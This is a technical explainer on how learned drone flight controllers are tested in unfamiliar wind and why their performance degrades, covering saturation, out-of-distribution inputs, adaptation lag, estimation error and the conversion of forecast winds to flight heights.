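# Testing learned flight controllers in adverse wind and reporting how their performance degrades

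## Learned flight controllers, wind and distribution shift

A flight controller is the software that turns an aircraft's sensor readings into motor commands, many times a second, to keep the aircraft stable and on its commanded path. In a learned controller, at least one part of that software is fitted to data or trained by trial and error. In a classical controller, engineers write the control laws by hand and tune a few numbers. Small drones now fly with both kinds. Wind is the main outside disturbance at the low heights where these drones operate, and a learned controller that works well in the winds it was trained on can fly less accurately, or crash, in different winds.

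### Hovering in wind

Most of the research concerns quadrotors, drones with four upward-facing rotors. A quadrotor's controller can vary only the thrust of each rotor, as *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control* (2026) describes in its aircraft model. More thrust from all four rotors makes the drone climb, and more thrust on one side tilts it. To resist a sideways push, the drone must tilt so that part of its thrust opposes the push.

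The drag on a drone depends on the relative wind, which is the velocity of the air minus the drone's velocity. A drone hovering in an 8 m/s wind has the same airflow over it as one crossing still air at 8 m/s. To keep the hovering drone from drifting downwind, the controller tilts it into the wind until the horizontal part of the thrust cancels the drag. Tilting leaves less of the thrust to hold the drone up, so the rotors must also spin faster. If the drag alone would accelerate the drone at *a*, and gravity alone at *g*, the balance requires a tilt angle θ with tan θ = *a*/*g* and a total thrust of √(1 + (*a*/*g*)²) times the drone's weight.

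The size of *a* depends heavily on the aircraft. The simulation study *Statistical Turbulence and High-Fidelity Disturbance Fields for Quadrotor Flight Control* (Huang, 2026) puts it at about 8 m/s² for a 27-gram drone in an 8 m/s wind, but only 0.5 m/s² for a 0.83 kg racing drone. At those values, the small drone must lean about 39 degrees and produce nearly 30 per cent more thrust than in calm air, while the racer leans 3 degrees and needs almost no extra thrust. A drone's control authority is the force and torque it still has available to oppose a disturbance. Once a motor or tilt command reaches its limit, which engineers call saturation, no controller can push harder.

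Real wind keeps changing, so the controller must keep correcting. In each cycle it estimates the drone's position, velocity and orientation from the sensors, compares them with the commanded values and issues new motor commands. *Neural-Fly Enables Rapid Learning for Agile Flight in Strong Winds* (O'Connell, Shi and colleagues, 2022) gives about 100 cycles a second as typical for a quadrotor. It also describes the usual design, in which a position controller calculates the force the drone needs, an attitude controller turns the drone so that its thrust points in that direction, and a mixer divides the thrust among the rotors.

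### PID and geometric control

Proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control is the common default for these layers, and the off-the-shelf autopilot PX4 uses it in each. The proportional term responds to the current error, so when a drone is one metre downwind of its target, this term tilts it back towards the target. The derivative term responds to how fast the error is changing and damps the return. With only these two terms (a PD controller), a drone in steady wind settles downwind of its target, where the corrective lean balances the drag. The integral term sums the error over time and grows until this offset is gone.

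Roll, pitch and yaw describe most orientations well but break down at some. Geometric control avoids this problem by treating the drone's rotation as a single mathematical object. In one numerical example from *Control of Complex Maneuvers for a Quadrotor UAV* (Lee, Leok and McClamroch, 2010), a quadrotor using this method recovers from an upside-down start. *Leveling the Playing Field* (Kunapuli, Welde and colleagues, 2025) describes the method as two linked PD loops. The position loop computes a desired acceleration, which fixes the direction in which the thrust must point, and the attitude loop turns the drone to match. The basic version has no integral term, so it settles with an offset in steady wind.

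Neither method needs training, but each depends on its gains, the tuned numbers that set how strongly it reacts. Huang flew the simulated 0.83 kg racer with PID gains meant for the 27-gram drone. In the windy conditions of the main comparison, the racer crashed on every flight with those gains but never crashed with a geometric controller whose gains were tuned for it.

### Three kinds of learned controller

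Researchers use "learned" for three different designs. A tester needs to know which one is on the aircraft, because the designs differ in what can change between flights.

The most thoroughly learned design is a policy trained by reinforcement learning, a method in which software improves by trial and error. The policy is a function, usually a neural network, that maps observations to actions. Kunapuli and colleagues trained a policy whose observations are the drone's errors in position, orientation, velocity and rotation rate, plus the direction of gravity. Its actions are a total thrust and three turning moments. During training, the policy flies a simulated drone and receives a reward at each step, which is higher the closer the drone stays to its path. Over many millions of simulated steps, the training algorithm adjusts the network's weights to raise the total reward. After training,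 the weights usually stay fixed.

A policy trained in only one simulated world tends to fit that world too closely. The standard remedy is domain randomization, in which the simulator draws new conditions at random for each episode, or practice flight. Huang randomizes the wind, and others randomize the drone's mass, drag or motor response. O'Connell and colleagues point out that such training aims at good average performance over the whole range of conditions and gives up some precision in any particular one.

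A more cautious design keeps a classical controller and adds a learned correction to its output. In *Tilt-Rotor Quadcopter with Learned Residual Control and Mode-Dependent State Estimation* (2026), for example, a PD controller holds the drone in place, and a small neural network supplies the extra command that removes the steady offset in wind. The designers bound the network's output to limit the harm from a bad correction.

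In the remaining design, part of the learned model keeps changing during flight. In Neural-Fly, the system of O'Connell and colleagues, a neural network is first trained on 12 minutes of flight data from six wind conditions to learn a set of basic force patterns that recur in all winds. In flight, the controller treats the current wind force as a weighted mixture of those patterns and keeps updating the weights using the tracking error (the distance between commanded and flown position) and the error in its own force prediction. Because only these few weights change, the update is fast enough for the control loop. In wind tunnel flights at wind speeds up to 12.1 m/s, the drone's average tracking error was 35 per cent below that of the best competing adaptive method.

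Newer systems extend the idea. *Learning Agile Quadrotor Flight in the Real World* (2026) adds a neural correction to a physics model of the drone and trains the correction online on the model's one-step prediction errors. *Efficient Domain-Adaptive Policy Learning via Kernel Representation with Application to Quadrotor Control* (2026) describes each disturbance by a few parameters that it estimates in flight. One of its stated limitations is that it does not address parameter values outside the training distribution. Adaptation therefore lets a controller handle a wider range of winds, but that range is still limited.

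These designs can overlap. In *RAPTOR*, Eschmann, Albani and Loianno (2025) trained a policy with only 2,084 weights, which stay fixed in flight. But the network has a memory that carries information from one cycle to the next, and within a fraction of a second its output adjusts to the drone it is flying. Two flights with identical software can therefore differ depending on what happened moments earlier.

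### Words for wind

Weather services describe wind with averages. The mean wind is the average speed over a stated period, and the Met Office's *How we measure wind* uses the ten minutes before the report. The Met Office defines a gust as the highest three-second average in a period. Three seconds is a long time for a drone, whose controller may run 300 cycles in that time. Flight engineers also use "gust" for a single rise and fall in the wind, so a test report needs to make clear which meaning applies.

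Turbulence intensity is the standard deviation of the wind speed divided by its mean, and it measures how unsteady the wind is. A wind that averages 8 m/s with a standard deviation of 0.8 m/s has a turbulence intensity of 10 per cent. The World Meteorological Organization's guidance *Measurement of Surface Wind* lists the standard deviation and the three-second peak gust as the two measures of gustiness suitable for routine use.

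Wind shear is a change in wind over distance. For a drone, the change is mainly with height, because friction slows the air near the ground. In the most detailed of Huang's simulated wind fields, the mean speed was 7.8 m/s at about 10 metres and 5.1 m/s at about 1.2 metres. The fluctuations were larger near the ground, so the turbulence intensity rose from 10 per cent at the upper height to about 23 per cent at the lower. Wind reports usually give the speed at 10 metres, so a drone close to the ground in this field would have met a slower and much more turbulent wind than the reported figure suggests.

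### Distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a controller was trained in and those it flies in. Suppose a policy was trained in steady simulated winds of up to 8 m/s. An operator then flies the drone beside a building on a day when the forecast is also 8 m/s, and the air comes round the corner in bursts from changing directions. The wind at the drone is outside the training conditions, even though the forecast speed is within them. Distribution shift takes several forms, and a test that covers one may reveal nothing about how the controller handles another.

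The simplest shift is to stronger wind of the same kind. *Wind-Aware Reinforcement Learning Control of a Small Quadrotor* (2026) trained a policy in simulation at 3 to 12 m/s and tested it at 13 to 15 m/s. Its average error was 1.30 m, against 5.19 m for a PD controller without wind information, and it did better than the PD controller in all 90 episodes. The learned correction in *Tilt-Rotor Quadcopter with Learned Residual Control and Mode-Dependent State Estimation* also kept its advantage beyond its training range. It cut the steady error by about 49 per cent both at 1.5 m/s, which was inside the range, and at 3.9 m/s, which was outside it, but the remaining error rose from 6 to 16 centimetres. A controller can thus keep the same percentage advantage over another while flying much less accurately, which matters to an operator who needs the drone within 10 centimetres of a target. The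 test was also narrow, with constant wind and only one speed outside the training range.

The structure of the wind can also change while its mean speed stays the same. An average of 8 m/s may describe a smooth flow, a series of separate gusts, random turbulence, or turbulence with large vortices. Huang trained policies in these different kinds of wind and tested each policy in all of them, holding the mean speed and turbulence intensity equal across the windy cases. The mismatch made little difference for the racing drone, whose average error stayed between 0.29 and 0.33 m in every pairing. The choice of training wind mattered more for the 27-gram drone, whose crash rate in the same turbulent 8 m/s wind ranged from 36 to 58 per cent depending on which wind it had trained in. *WAND* (2026) tests a system for steering quadrotors among obstacles in wind, and also reports success separately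 for constant, turbulent, gusty and mixed wind.

New combinations of familiar factors are harder to foresee. A policy may have trained with heavy loads in calm air and light loads in wind, but never with a heavy load in wind. The outdoor flights of Eschmann and colleagues come close to this case. Their training varied the drone's mass and represented wind only as a random outside force. Outdoors, in a wind of about 7 m/s gusting to 10 m/s, the drone hovered with up to 1.2 kg of water bottles attached and followed trajectories with 600 grams. Without the bottles, it flew at up to 10 m/s over the ground, and at times at more than 15 m/s relative to the air. The combination matters here because a drone flying at 10 m/s into a 7 m/s wind has an airspeed of 17 m/s. Practice at 10 m/s in still air and practice at hovering in a 7 m/s wind would not include that airspeed, though each would look like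 adequate preparation.

### MonoRace and the limits of a racing result

Learned flight control has advanced quickly. In 2022 a system named Swift beat champion drone pilots on an indoor track whose conditions its developers controlled. In April 2025 a drone from Delft University of Technology (TU Delft) also beat champion pilots, but at an event organised by others, with hardware and a track its developers had not designed. TU Delft describes this as the first time a drone beat human pilots in an international racing competition. *Science Robotics* published the work on 14 October 2026, according to Live Science's *World's fastest AI-powered racing drone outflies the best human pilots*.

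MonoRace is a 966-gram drone that navigates with one camera and a motion sensor. Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues (*MonoRace*, 2026) trained its policy by reinforcement learning in simulation. The policy, a network with three layers of 64 neurons, sends commands straight to the motors 500 times a second, with no classical controller in between. The drone flew two laps through eleven gates in 16.56 seconds, reached 28.23 m/s and beat three former world champions. The team's most reliable network, a slower one, succeeded on 88.4 per cent of its 43 flights, while the network that won the time trial succeeded on five of seven. Both of the winning network's crashes followed accelerations beyond what the motion sensor could measure.

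Neither the race nor the training included wind. The race took place in a hall of 100 by 30 metres, and the simulator computed drag from the drone's own velocity, with no term for moving air. Domain randomization varied the drag, thrust and motor properties, by 40 or 50 per cent either way for most of the networks, but not the wind. At 28 m/s, the drone did cope with airflow as fast as a storm's. But in still air the drone's velocity determines the drag, so a policy that receives the velocity has enough information to anticipate the force. In wind, velocity alone no longer determines the drag, because the same velocity can occur with a strong push from any side.

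An operator deciding whether to make a delivery in windy weather needs to know how much worse their particular aircraft flies as the wind rises, and at what wind speed it fails. Lap times are little help with this, as are results showing that a learned controller beat a classical one in different wind.

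## How unfamiliar wind degrades a learned controller

A drone may drift off course in strong wind because it has no thrust left to resist the wind, or because its network gives the wrong commands even though thrust is available. More training can fix the second problem but not the first. The flight log, the autopilot's time-stamped record of sensor readings, estimates and commands, usually contains enough information to distinguish between these and other causes.

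### Lost control authority

The drag that a hovering drone must lean against is ½ρC_dA·v², where ρ is the density of the air, v is the relative wind speed, and C_dA is the drag area, a single number for the drone's size and shape. Dividing the drag by the weight *mg* gives the lean angle θ:

tan θ = ½ρC_dA·v² / (mg)

The simulated quadrotor in Tasim and Sun's *Wind-Aware Reinforcement Learning Control of a Small Quadrotor* has a mass of 2.59 kg, a drag area of 0.038 m² and a classical controller that never commands a lean of more than 35 degrees. In air of normal density (1.225 kg/m³), it must lean about 7.5 degrees to hold its position in a 12 m/s wind and 20 degrees at 20 m/s, and it reaches the 35-degree limit at about 28 m/s. In stronger wind it drifts downwind. At 30 m/s, for example, it would drift at about 2 m/s, which reduces the relative wind to 28 m/s.

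Training cannot remove this limit, and flying upwind brings the drone closer to it by adding to v. In an 18 m/s wind, the same quadrotor can hover with a lean of about 17 degrees. Flying upwind at 10 m/s raises its relative wind to 28 m/s, which puts it at its limit, while flying downwind at the same speed takes a lean of only 3 degrees. Tasim and Sun say their classical controller strayed so far from a back-and-forth survey pattern in strong wind because the drag on the upwind legs exceeded what the capped lean could oppose. Gusts can also push a drone past its limit. In a wind averaging 20 m/s with a turbulence intensity of 20 per cent, 28 m/s is two standard deviations above the mean. If the speeds follow a bell curve, the drone spends about 2 per cent of the flight beyond its limit.

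The 35-degree cap is a software setting. A lean of 35 degrees takes thrust equal to 1.22 times the drone's weight, and this drone can produce 2.5 times its weight. Engineers can therefore raise the cap, but that leaves less thrust in reserve for climbing and correcting. The calculated wind limit is also somewhat too high, because a leaning drone exposes more of its broad upper face to the wind, which increases its drag area. A tester can measure the real limit in calm air, because the drone's top level speed with the same tilt cap equals the strongest steady wind in which it can hover.

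When a drone runs out of control authority, the tilt command or at least one motor command in its log stays at its maximum, and the position error then grows downwind. If the motors have reached their limit, the drone may also sink or turn. Huang records the share of flight time spent at the thrust limit, which is worth computing for every windy flight. Total thrust alone can be misleading because one motor may be at its maximum while the other three are still below theirs. A learned correction may also have its own limit. Tasim and Sun cap their policy's thrust correction at 10 newtons, about two-fifths of the drone's weight, so the correction can saturate long before the motors do.

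### Inputs outside the training data

A network's output is reliable only for inputs close to its training data. Stronger wind moves the inputs away from that data because the drone tilts further, runs its motors faster and follows a different path. O'Connell and colleagues found that the whole distribution of pitch angles in their training flights shifted with wind speed.

The controller's inputs can change by a larger factor than the wind speed does. When drag grows with the square of the speed, doubling the wind speed roughly quadruples the lean angle. The 2.59 kg quadrotor leans 1.9 degrees in a 6 m/s wind and 7.5 degrees in a 12 m/s wind. Training data from winds up to 6 m/s will include larger angles during turns and braking, but not as a steady condition.

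A network can also learn a misleading correlation within its training range. If the drone always leaned a certain way in a certain wind during training, the network may treat that lean as a sign of the wind and predict a wind force even when the drone leans for another reason, such as braking in still air. O'Connell and colleagues guard against this by training a second network to use the first network's output to identify which of the six training winds a sample came from. The training penalises the first network whenever the second succeeds, which pushes information about the particular wind out of the shared force patterns and into the weights that change in flight.

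Some policies receive an estimate of the disturbance as an input, which also has a training range. In *Efficient Domain-Adaptive Policy Learning via Kernel Representation with Application to Quadrotor Control*, Zhou, Tan and Tzoumas compare their method with an earlier policy trained on disturbances of up to 2 m/s² along each axis. That range covers winds of up to about 15 m/s for the 2.59 kg quadrotor, but only about 2 m/s for the 27-gram drone in Huang's simulations. Interpreting a training range stated as a force or an acceleration therefore requires converting it to wind speed for the specific aircraft.

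A controller can even create the shift itself. The learned correction in *Tilt-Rotor Quadcopter with Learned Residual Control and Mode-Dependent State Estimation* was trained only on flights of the PD controller, which left the drone steadily downwind of its target. With the correction active, the drone sits closer to the target, in states that those flights rarely visited. The designers name DAgger as the standard remedy but had not yet applied it. DAgger involves flying with the learned controller, labeling the states it reaches with the correct commands, and retraining on them.

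When unfamiliar inputs are the cause, the error grows even though the motors are below their limits. The commands may oscillate, or settle at a value that leaves a constant offset. To test this explanation, an analyst needs the training data, or at least the range of each input. The analyst can then mark when logged inputs fall outside those ranges. Checking each input separately misses new combinations, such as a lean angle and a speed that each appeared in training but never together. Measuring the distance from each logged state to the nearest training samples catches more of these combinations, and the same comparison can run on board to monitor the flight.

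### Adaptation lag

Controllers that adapt in flight are meant to solve the problem of unfamiliar wind, but each of them needs time to do it. Neural-Fly, the system of O'Connell and colleagues, shows where the time goes. It models the wind force *f* as

*f* ≈ φ(*x*)·*a*

Here *x* is the drone's state, φ stands for the learned force patterns, and *a* for the weights that depend on the wind. In each cycle the controller computes the predicted force φâ from its current estimate of the weights, â, and subtracts it from the commanded force, so that the thrust opposes the wind before an error builds up. It updates the estimate by the rule

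dâ/dt = −λâ − Pφᵀ R⁻¹(φâ − *y*) + Pφᵀ*s*

The first term pulls the weights gently towards zero, which keeps them from drifting. The second corrects them when the predicted force differs from the measured force *y*. The third corrects them when the drone is off its path, with *s* combining the position and velocity errors. P and R set the size of the corrections. A large R, suited to noisy measurements, weakens the second term and slows adaptation.

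O'Connell and colleagues prove that the tracking error shrinks to within a bound with three parts. The first grows with the misfit between the learned patterns and the true force, and the second with the measurement noise. The third grows with how fast the ideal weights change, which depends on how fast the wind changes. It also grows slightly with the size of the weights, because of the pull towards zero. A rapidly changing wind therefore leaves an error even with perfect patterns and perfect sensors. The proof assumes that the drone can deliver the commanded force, so it does not cover saturation.

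A simple calculation shows that an estimator corrects less of a gust the faster the gust changes. If an estimator closes 63 per cent of any gap between its estimate and the actual wind force in 0.2 seconds, it leaves about 20 per cent of the fluctuation uncorrected when the force rises and falls once every 6.3 seconds, and 78 per cent when it does so once a second. A pure delay is worse, because late compensation can push the wrong way. Once a fluctuation's period is shorter than six times the delay, the compensation increases the total disturbance.

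Wind tunnel flights by O'Connell and colleagues are consistent with this. When they replaced a steady 8.5 m/s wind with one that oscillated around the same mean every 6.3 seconds, the average error of a controller relying on a slow integral term rose from 14.7 to 28.2 cm, while Neural-Fly's rose only from 5.3 to 6.9 cm. However, the air behind a building fluctuates faster than this.

Some systems adapt much more slowly than Neural-Fly because they retrain whole networks in flight. *Learning on the Fly* (2025) refits its model of the unexplained forces every 3 seconds and its policy every 5 seconds, using the last 2 seconds of flight data when hovering and the last 5 when following a path. A three-second gust can begin and end between two policy updates. *Real-Time Disturbance-Aware Koopman Model Predictive Control for Quadrotors in Spatially Varying Winds* (2026) also learns from a 5-second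 buffer, and a drone flying at 10 m/s covers 50 metres in that time. Ordinary feedback still acts between updates, but the drone loses the benefit of adaptation when the wind changes most.

In their kernel-based paper of June 2026, Zhou and colleagues model the disturbance as a sum of 25 randomly chosen wave-shaped functions of the drone's velocity, orientation and recent commands. Coefficients set the size of each wave, and another number, the bandwidth, sets how sharply the waves vary. In training, the simulator draws the coefficients and the bandwidth at random, and the policy receives both as inputs. In flight, the software adjusts both after every control step to reduce the gap between the predicted and measured disturbance.

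In simulation, this adaptation cut the tracking error from around 40 cm to around 4 cm. On a real Crazyflie, a palm-sized research drone, in fan wind varying between 1.5 and 2.5 m/s, it cut the error only from 10.8 to 8.8 cm. Zhou and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to slower updates. They had reduced the update step to a fifth of its simulated size to keep noisy sensor data from causing aggressive commands. Neural-Fly has the same trade-off between noise and lag.

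The team acknowledges that the method is restricted to parameter values like those in training and has no formal guarantee of stability. It may also suffer from "bursting", a known fault of adaptive control in which the parameters drift unnoticed during uneventful flight and then cause a sudden spell of large errors. The team did not see bursting in its experiments, but fan wind of 2.5 m/s is a mild test for a fault it expects during rapid shifts.

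When adaptation lags, a plot of the flight log shows the controller's force estimate trailing the force calculated afterwards from the recorded motion by a roughly constant time. The position error jumps when a gust arrives and often jumps the other way when it ends, because the controller is still compensating for wind that has stopped. In bursting, the adapted parameters drift during calm flight before the error appears. If a parameter stays at the limit of its permitted range, the wind probably exceeds what the controller can represent.

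### Errors in position and wind estimates

A controller acts on estimates of the drone's position and motion, so even a perfect policy will fly to the wrong place if those estimates are wrong. Neural-Fly is especially sensitive to such errors because it infers the wind force from the drone's motion, so an error in the motion estimate causes an error in the force estimate. Indoors, cameras located the drone to about 1 cm. Outdoors, O'Connell and colleagues used GPS and report that the force estimates became less precise. The average tracking error outdoors was 7.5 cm in a breeze of up to about 17 km/h, roughly double the indoor figure at a similar wind speed, although natural gusts may account for part of the difference.

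Errors in estimating position can limit how accurately a drone hovers. In the tilt-rotor study, the position estimator has a typical error of 23 cm, while the learned correction leaves a steady error of only 6 cm in the wind it was trained on. A better correction would therefore make little difference to where the drone hovers.

Delay and noise in wind estimates can also limit a learned controller. The estimator in Tasim and Sun's study learned to output the mean wind without the turbulence, and a filter with a time constant of 3 seconds then smooths the result. The policy therefore receives a delayed average and no direct information about gusts. In the climbing flights with the lightest wind, which averaged 3 m/s at the reference height, the policy tracked slightly better with its wind inputs set to zero, because the estimate added more noise than information.

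Unlike the other causes, errors in the drone's state estimate may not show up in its own log. The logged tracking error is the distance between the commanded and estimated positions, so it can stay small while the drone drifts. Finding the fault requires an independent measurement, such as a motion-capture system, a survey-grade satellite receiver or a fixed camera. Without one, the best clue is a growing disagreement between the sensor readings and the estimator's predictions of them. Sensors that reach their limits, as MonoRace's motion sensor did, can also cause estimation errors.

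### Vertical gusts and coherent structures

In many training simulators, the wind blows only horizontally or the turbulence is purely random. Real air near buildings, trees and slopes also moves up and down, and it contains coherent structures, which are features such as vortices and gust fronts that keep their shape as they pass.

Vertical gusts matter most to aircraft with wings because they change the angle at which air meets the wing, while horizontal gusts change only the air's speed. New Atlas' *Robotic bird targets drones' biggest aerodynamic shortcoming* reports research at RMIT University and the University of Bristol in which a vertical gust changed the lift of a small wing 25 to 100 times as much as a horizontal gust of equal strength. That ratio does not apply to multirotors, which get their lift from rotors. But a downdraught does reduce thrust at a given rotor speed, and a drone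 leaning into the wind already needs extra thrust. According to *A wind-tunnel gust generator for soaring birds and small UAVs*, smaller aircraft are easier to upset, and conventional control systems lack the authority and speed to counter gusts effectively.

In Huang's simulations, training in wind with realistic structures brought little benefit, but the simulations were a weak test of such training. The drone hovered at 1 metre, where the most detailed wind field fluctuated by about 0.24 m/s vertically and 1.15 m/s along the wind. At 10 metres, the fluctuations were 0.48 m/s vertically and 0.79 m/s along the wind. The simulator also applied the wind force at the drone's centre, so a vortex could push the drone but not twist it. A real vortex about as wide as the drone can twist it by lifting one side and pressing down on the other.

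A vertical gust appears in the log as a jump in altitude error and a swing in total thrust, with little change in tilt. A small vortex jolts the roll or pitch rate, and the motors on opposite sides run at different speeds to correct it. These errors tend to cluster at certain places. If the drone is disturbed at the same corner on every pass but flies well over open ground at the same reported wind speed, the structure of the airflow is a better explanation than its speed.

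### What wind randomization buys and costs

In *Evaluating reinforcement learning-based neural controllers for quadcopter navigation in windy conditions* (2025), Andres, Martinez and colleagues measured how domain randomization over wind changes a policy's flying. Using AirSim, an open-source drone simulator, they trained policies that send a velocity command to a conventional controller ten times a second. Each policy then flew four courses in calm air and in a horizontal 10 m/s wind from random directions, and had to pass within 0.5 m of every waypoint. Each step in the table is one command, so fewer steps mean a quicker flight.

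| Training condition | Success in calm air | Steps in calm air | Success in 10 m/s wind | Steps in 10 m/s wind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No wind | 100% | 65.9 | 82% | 130.7 |
| 10 m/s wind | 96% | 92.6 | 97% | 85.3 |
| 0–10 m/s wind | 96% | 81.4 | 78% | 122.5 |
| 0–10 m/s wind, with the wind as an input | 100% | 70.1 | 98% | 92.1 |
| No wind, waypoint tolerance of 0.1 m | 100% | 57.8 | 100% | 83.5 |

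Training in a 10 m/s wind raised the success rate in that wind from 82 to 97 per cent, but the policy then needed 40 per cent more steps in calm air. A policy that cannot detect the wind speed has to fly in one compromise style in all conditions. When Andres and colleagues supplied the wind as an input and varied its speed in training, the policy needed about 6 per cent more steps in calm air. They also found that the commands of policies trained in wind without a wind input depended more on roll, pitch and rotation rates, which suggests that these policies were inferring the wind from the drone's attitude.

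Training on a wider range of wind speeds did not in itself make a policy safer. Without a wind input, the policy trained in winds of 0 to 10 m/s did worse in the windy test than the one trained without wind. The best results came from a policy trained without wind but to a stricter waypoint tolerance, so some apparent robustness to wind may come from flying precisely.

These figures somewhat overstate the policies' performance. The team used the test courses to choose the best checkpoint for each training condition, and the wind input was the simulator's true wind, which no real drone has. The team also trained only three policies per condition, so gaps of a few percentage points mean little.

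How much randomization hurts performance also depends on the aircraft. For Huang's racing drone, training in wind did not reduce accuracy in calm air. For the 27-gram drone, the policy trained without wind had the lowest crash rate in 8 m/s turbulence. Randomization can expose a policy to conditions otherwise missing from its training, but it does not help a drone that is close to its physical limit.

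### Telling a physical limit from a learning failure

Testers can tell most cases apart by checking the log for saturation and by flying a classical controller, tuned for the same aircraft, in the same wind.

If the learned and classical controllers both fail with their commands at the limit, the cause is almost certainly physical. Huang's 27-gram drone has a top speed of 8.3 m/s, and every controller failed in a 12 m/s wind. If the learned controller fails while its commands are below the limit and the classical one survives, the fault lies in the learning. In Huang's main comparison, on the racing drone, some learned policies crashed in up to 14 per cent of flights although none reached the thrust limit, and the geometric controller never crashed.

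Saturation alone does not prove that the aircraft has reached a physical limit, because a policy that oscillates may drive the motors to their maximum in a wind that a smoother controller handles at half thrust. Interpreting the log therefore requires the comparison flight. When both controllers fail below the limits, the next possible causes to check are those they share, such as the position estimator, the inner attitude loop or a communication delay.

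The classical controller has to be a fair comparison. The PID controller with borrowed gains crashed Huang's racing drone about 0.2 seconds into each flight, during the initial climb, even at 4 m/s. A tester who had flown only that controller might have concluded that the drone could not handle the wind.

The fault may also lie outside the learned part. In *GustPilot*, Habel, Khan and colleagues (2026) flew a 50-gram quadrotor through gates in fan wind of up to 3.5 m/s. A learned policy chose the velocity, and a conventional controller carried it out, using either PID or incremental nonlinear dynamic inversion (INDI). INDI compares the measured acceleration with the commanded one in every cycle and corrects the difference, without needing a model of the wind. Over 80 experiments, the success rate averaged 36.0 per cent with PID and 94.6 per cent with INDI. The drone therefore had enough thrust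 for that wind, and physical limits did not cause most of the PID failures. The comparison does not fully isolate the inner controller, because Habel and colleagues trained a separate policy with each one, but changing the inner controller would still have been a better first step than retraining the policy.

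## Stating the wind a controller was trained for and will meet

A wind is unfamiliar to a controller if it falls outside the training range, the set of wind conditions included in the controller's training. Operators care about the operating range, the set of conditions in which the aircraft may fly. Developers usually state the training range as simulator settings, while operators work from a forecast, so comparing the two ranges requires converting both to the same variables.

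### What "tested to 12 m/s" leaves open

"Tested to 12 m/s" can describe very different flights. The speed may be for 10 metres above the ground or for the drone's position, it may be an average over ten minutes or over a few seconds, and the air may have been smooth or turbulent.

Averaging time alone can change the reported wind speed by a third. In the most detailed of Huang's simulated winds, the speed 1.2 metres above the ground averaged 5.1 m/s with a standard deviation of 1.15 m/s, and its fluctuations stayed correlated for about 3.6 seconds. Ten-minute averages of this wind would vary by only about 0.1 m/s, but ten-second averages would vary by about 0.8 m/s. The windiest ten seconds of a ten-minute test would typically average nearly 7 m/s, so a tester could label the same flight 5 m/s or 7 m/s.

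Turbulence takes longer to measure than the mean wind. When Huang compared the two halves of a 300-second record, the turbulence statistics at flight heights differed by as much as 40 per cent. Doubling the record cut the worst difference to about 5 per cent. A turbulence intensity from a two-minute flight is therefore only a rough estimate.

The training range can be unclear even in a careful study. Huang gives the mean winds in training as 0 to 8 m/s in one passage and 0 to 12 m/s in another. The racing drone's policies mostly survived tests at 12 m/s. If the first range is right, that result shows they can handle wind beyond their training, but if the second is right, 12 m/s was within the training range.

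### From the forecast height to the drone

The reference wind is the mean wind at a stated height, usually 10 metres, and the encountered wind is what reaches the aircraft. The power-law wind profile converts one mean speed to the other:

U(z) = U_ref · (z / z_ref)^α

Here U(z) and U_ref are the mean wind speeds at height z and at the reference height z_ref. The shear exponent α sets how quickly the wind strengthens with height. Huang uses α = 1/7, a typical value for neutral conditions, in which the ground neither heats nor cools the air much.

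With that exponent, a forecast of 15 m/s at 10 metres becomes 15 × 10^(1/7), or about 21 m/s, at 100 metres. Gusts come on top of this. Their size follows from the turbulence intensity TI:

σ = TI × U

where σ is the standard deviation of the wind speed and U is the mean speed at the same height. If the turbulence intensity at 100 metres is 10 per cent, σ is 2.1 m/s, and a gust three standard deviations above the mean reaches 27 m/s. This gust pushes a hovering drone more than three times as hard as a steady 15 m/s wind. The 2.59 kg quadrotor discussed earlier can hold its position in at most about 28 m/s, so a forecast of 15 m/s would bring it almost to its limit.

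The result depends on the exponent. In *Wind-Aware Reinforcement Learning Control of a Small Quadrotor*, Tasim and Sun sample it between 0.08 and 0.15 for climbing flights, which puts the wind at 100 metres between 18 and 21 m/s for the same forecast. In the data for their wind estimator, they also turn the wind direction by 3 to 8 degrees per 100 metres of height. The power law doesn't account for this turning or for buildings, trees and hills.

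It is also less reliable close to the ground. Huang's detailed simulation instead aims for a logarithmic profile:

U(z) = (u* / κ) · ln(z / z₀)

where u* is the friction velocity (a measure of the ground's drag on the air), κ is a constant of about 0.41, and z₀ is the roughness length, 3 cm in this case. Starting from 7.8 m/s at 10 metres, both profiles give about 10.9 m/s at 100 metres. At 1 metre, however, the power law gives 5.6 m/s and the logarithmic profile 4.7 m/s.

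A reference wind can be lower than the wind a policy flew through in a study. In one of Tasim and Sun's example flights, the reference wind was 6 m/s, but the drone flew high enough to meet about 9.6 m/s. In a climb to 600 metres with a reference wind of 9 m/s, the wind reached about 12.7 m/s.

Tasim and Sun's tests at 13 to 15 m/s, outside the stated training range of 3 to 12 m/s, may have gone less far beyond training than it appears, because the simulator caps the horizontal wind at 20 m/s. If the wind at the drone's height is 1.6 times the reference wind, as in the 6 m/s example, a reference wind of 12 m/s becomes 19 m/s at the drone, and reference winds of 13, 14 and 15 m/s all become 20 m/s. The factor varies with height and exponent, so the cap will not have had this effect on every flight. Tasim and Sun also caution that the cap cuts off the strongest gusts.

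An operator can make the opposite mistake with a forecast. Suppose a policy trained in mean winds of up to 15 m/s at the drone, and the forecast is 12 m/s at 10 metres. The flight appears to be well within the training range, but at 80 metres the mean wind is 16 m/s. Rearranging the power law gives the height at which the drone leaves its training range:

z = z_ref · (U_max / U_ref)^(1/α)

where U_max is the strongest mean wind in training. In this example, the height is 10 × (15/12)^7, or about 48 metres. A drone inspecting a 100-metre tower would pass that height about halfway up, even if the weather stayed exactly as forecast.

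### Gusts and turbulence spectra

The standard deviation gives the size of the wind's fluctuations but not how quickly they occur. It also has to be taken at the height where the aircraft will fly, because in Huang's detailed wind the turbulence intensity was more than twice as great near the ground as at 10 metres.

For a single gust, engineers often use the 1-cosine shape:

w(s) = ½ · w_m · (1 − cos(2πs / d)), for s from 0 to d

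where w(s) is the gust speed after the aircraft has travelled a distance s into the gust, w_m is the peak speed, and d is the gust length. The speed rises smoothly from zero, peaks at the midpoint and returns to zero. The duration is d divided by the aircraft's airspeed. A 20-metre gust lasts 2.5 seconds for a drone hovering in an 8 m/s wind, but only 1.1 seconds for one flying upwind at 10 m/s over the ground.

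A training range therefore needs to include gust lengths as well as peak speeds. Huang suggests lengths of about one to ten rotor diameters for a quadrotor. For the racing drone's 5-inch propellers, that is at most 1.3 metres, but the simulated gusts were 5 to 50 metres long. The 1-cosine shape leaves out the smaller fluctuations within a gust, any gust that follows, and differences in wind across the aircraft. It also cannot represent a gust front, after which the wind stays strong.

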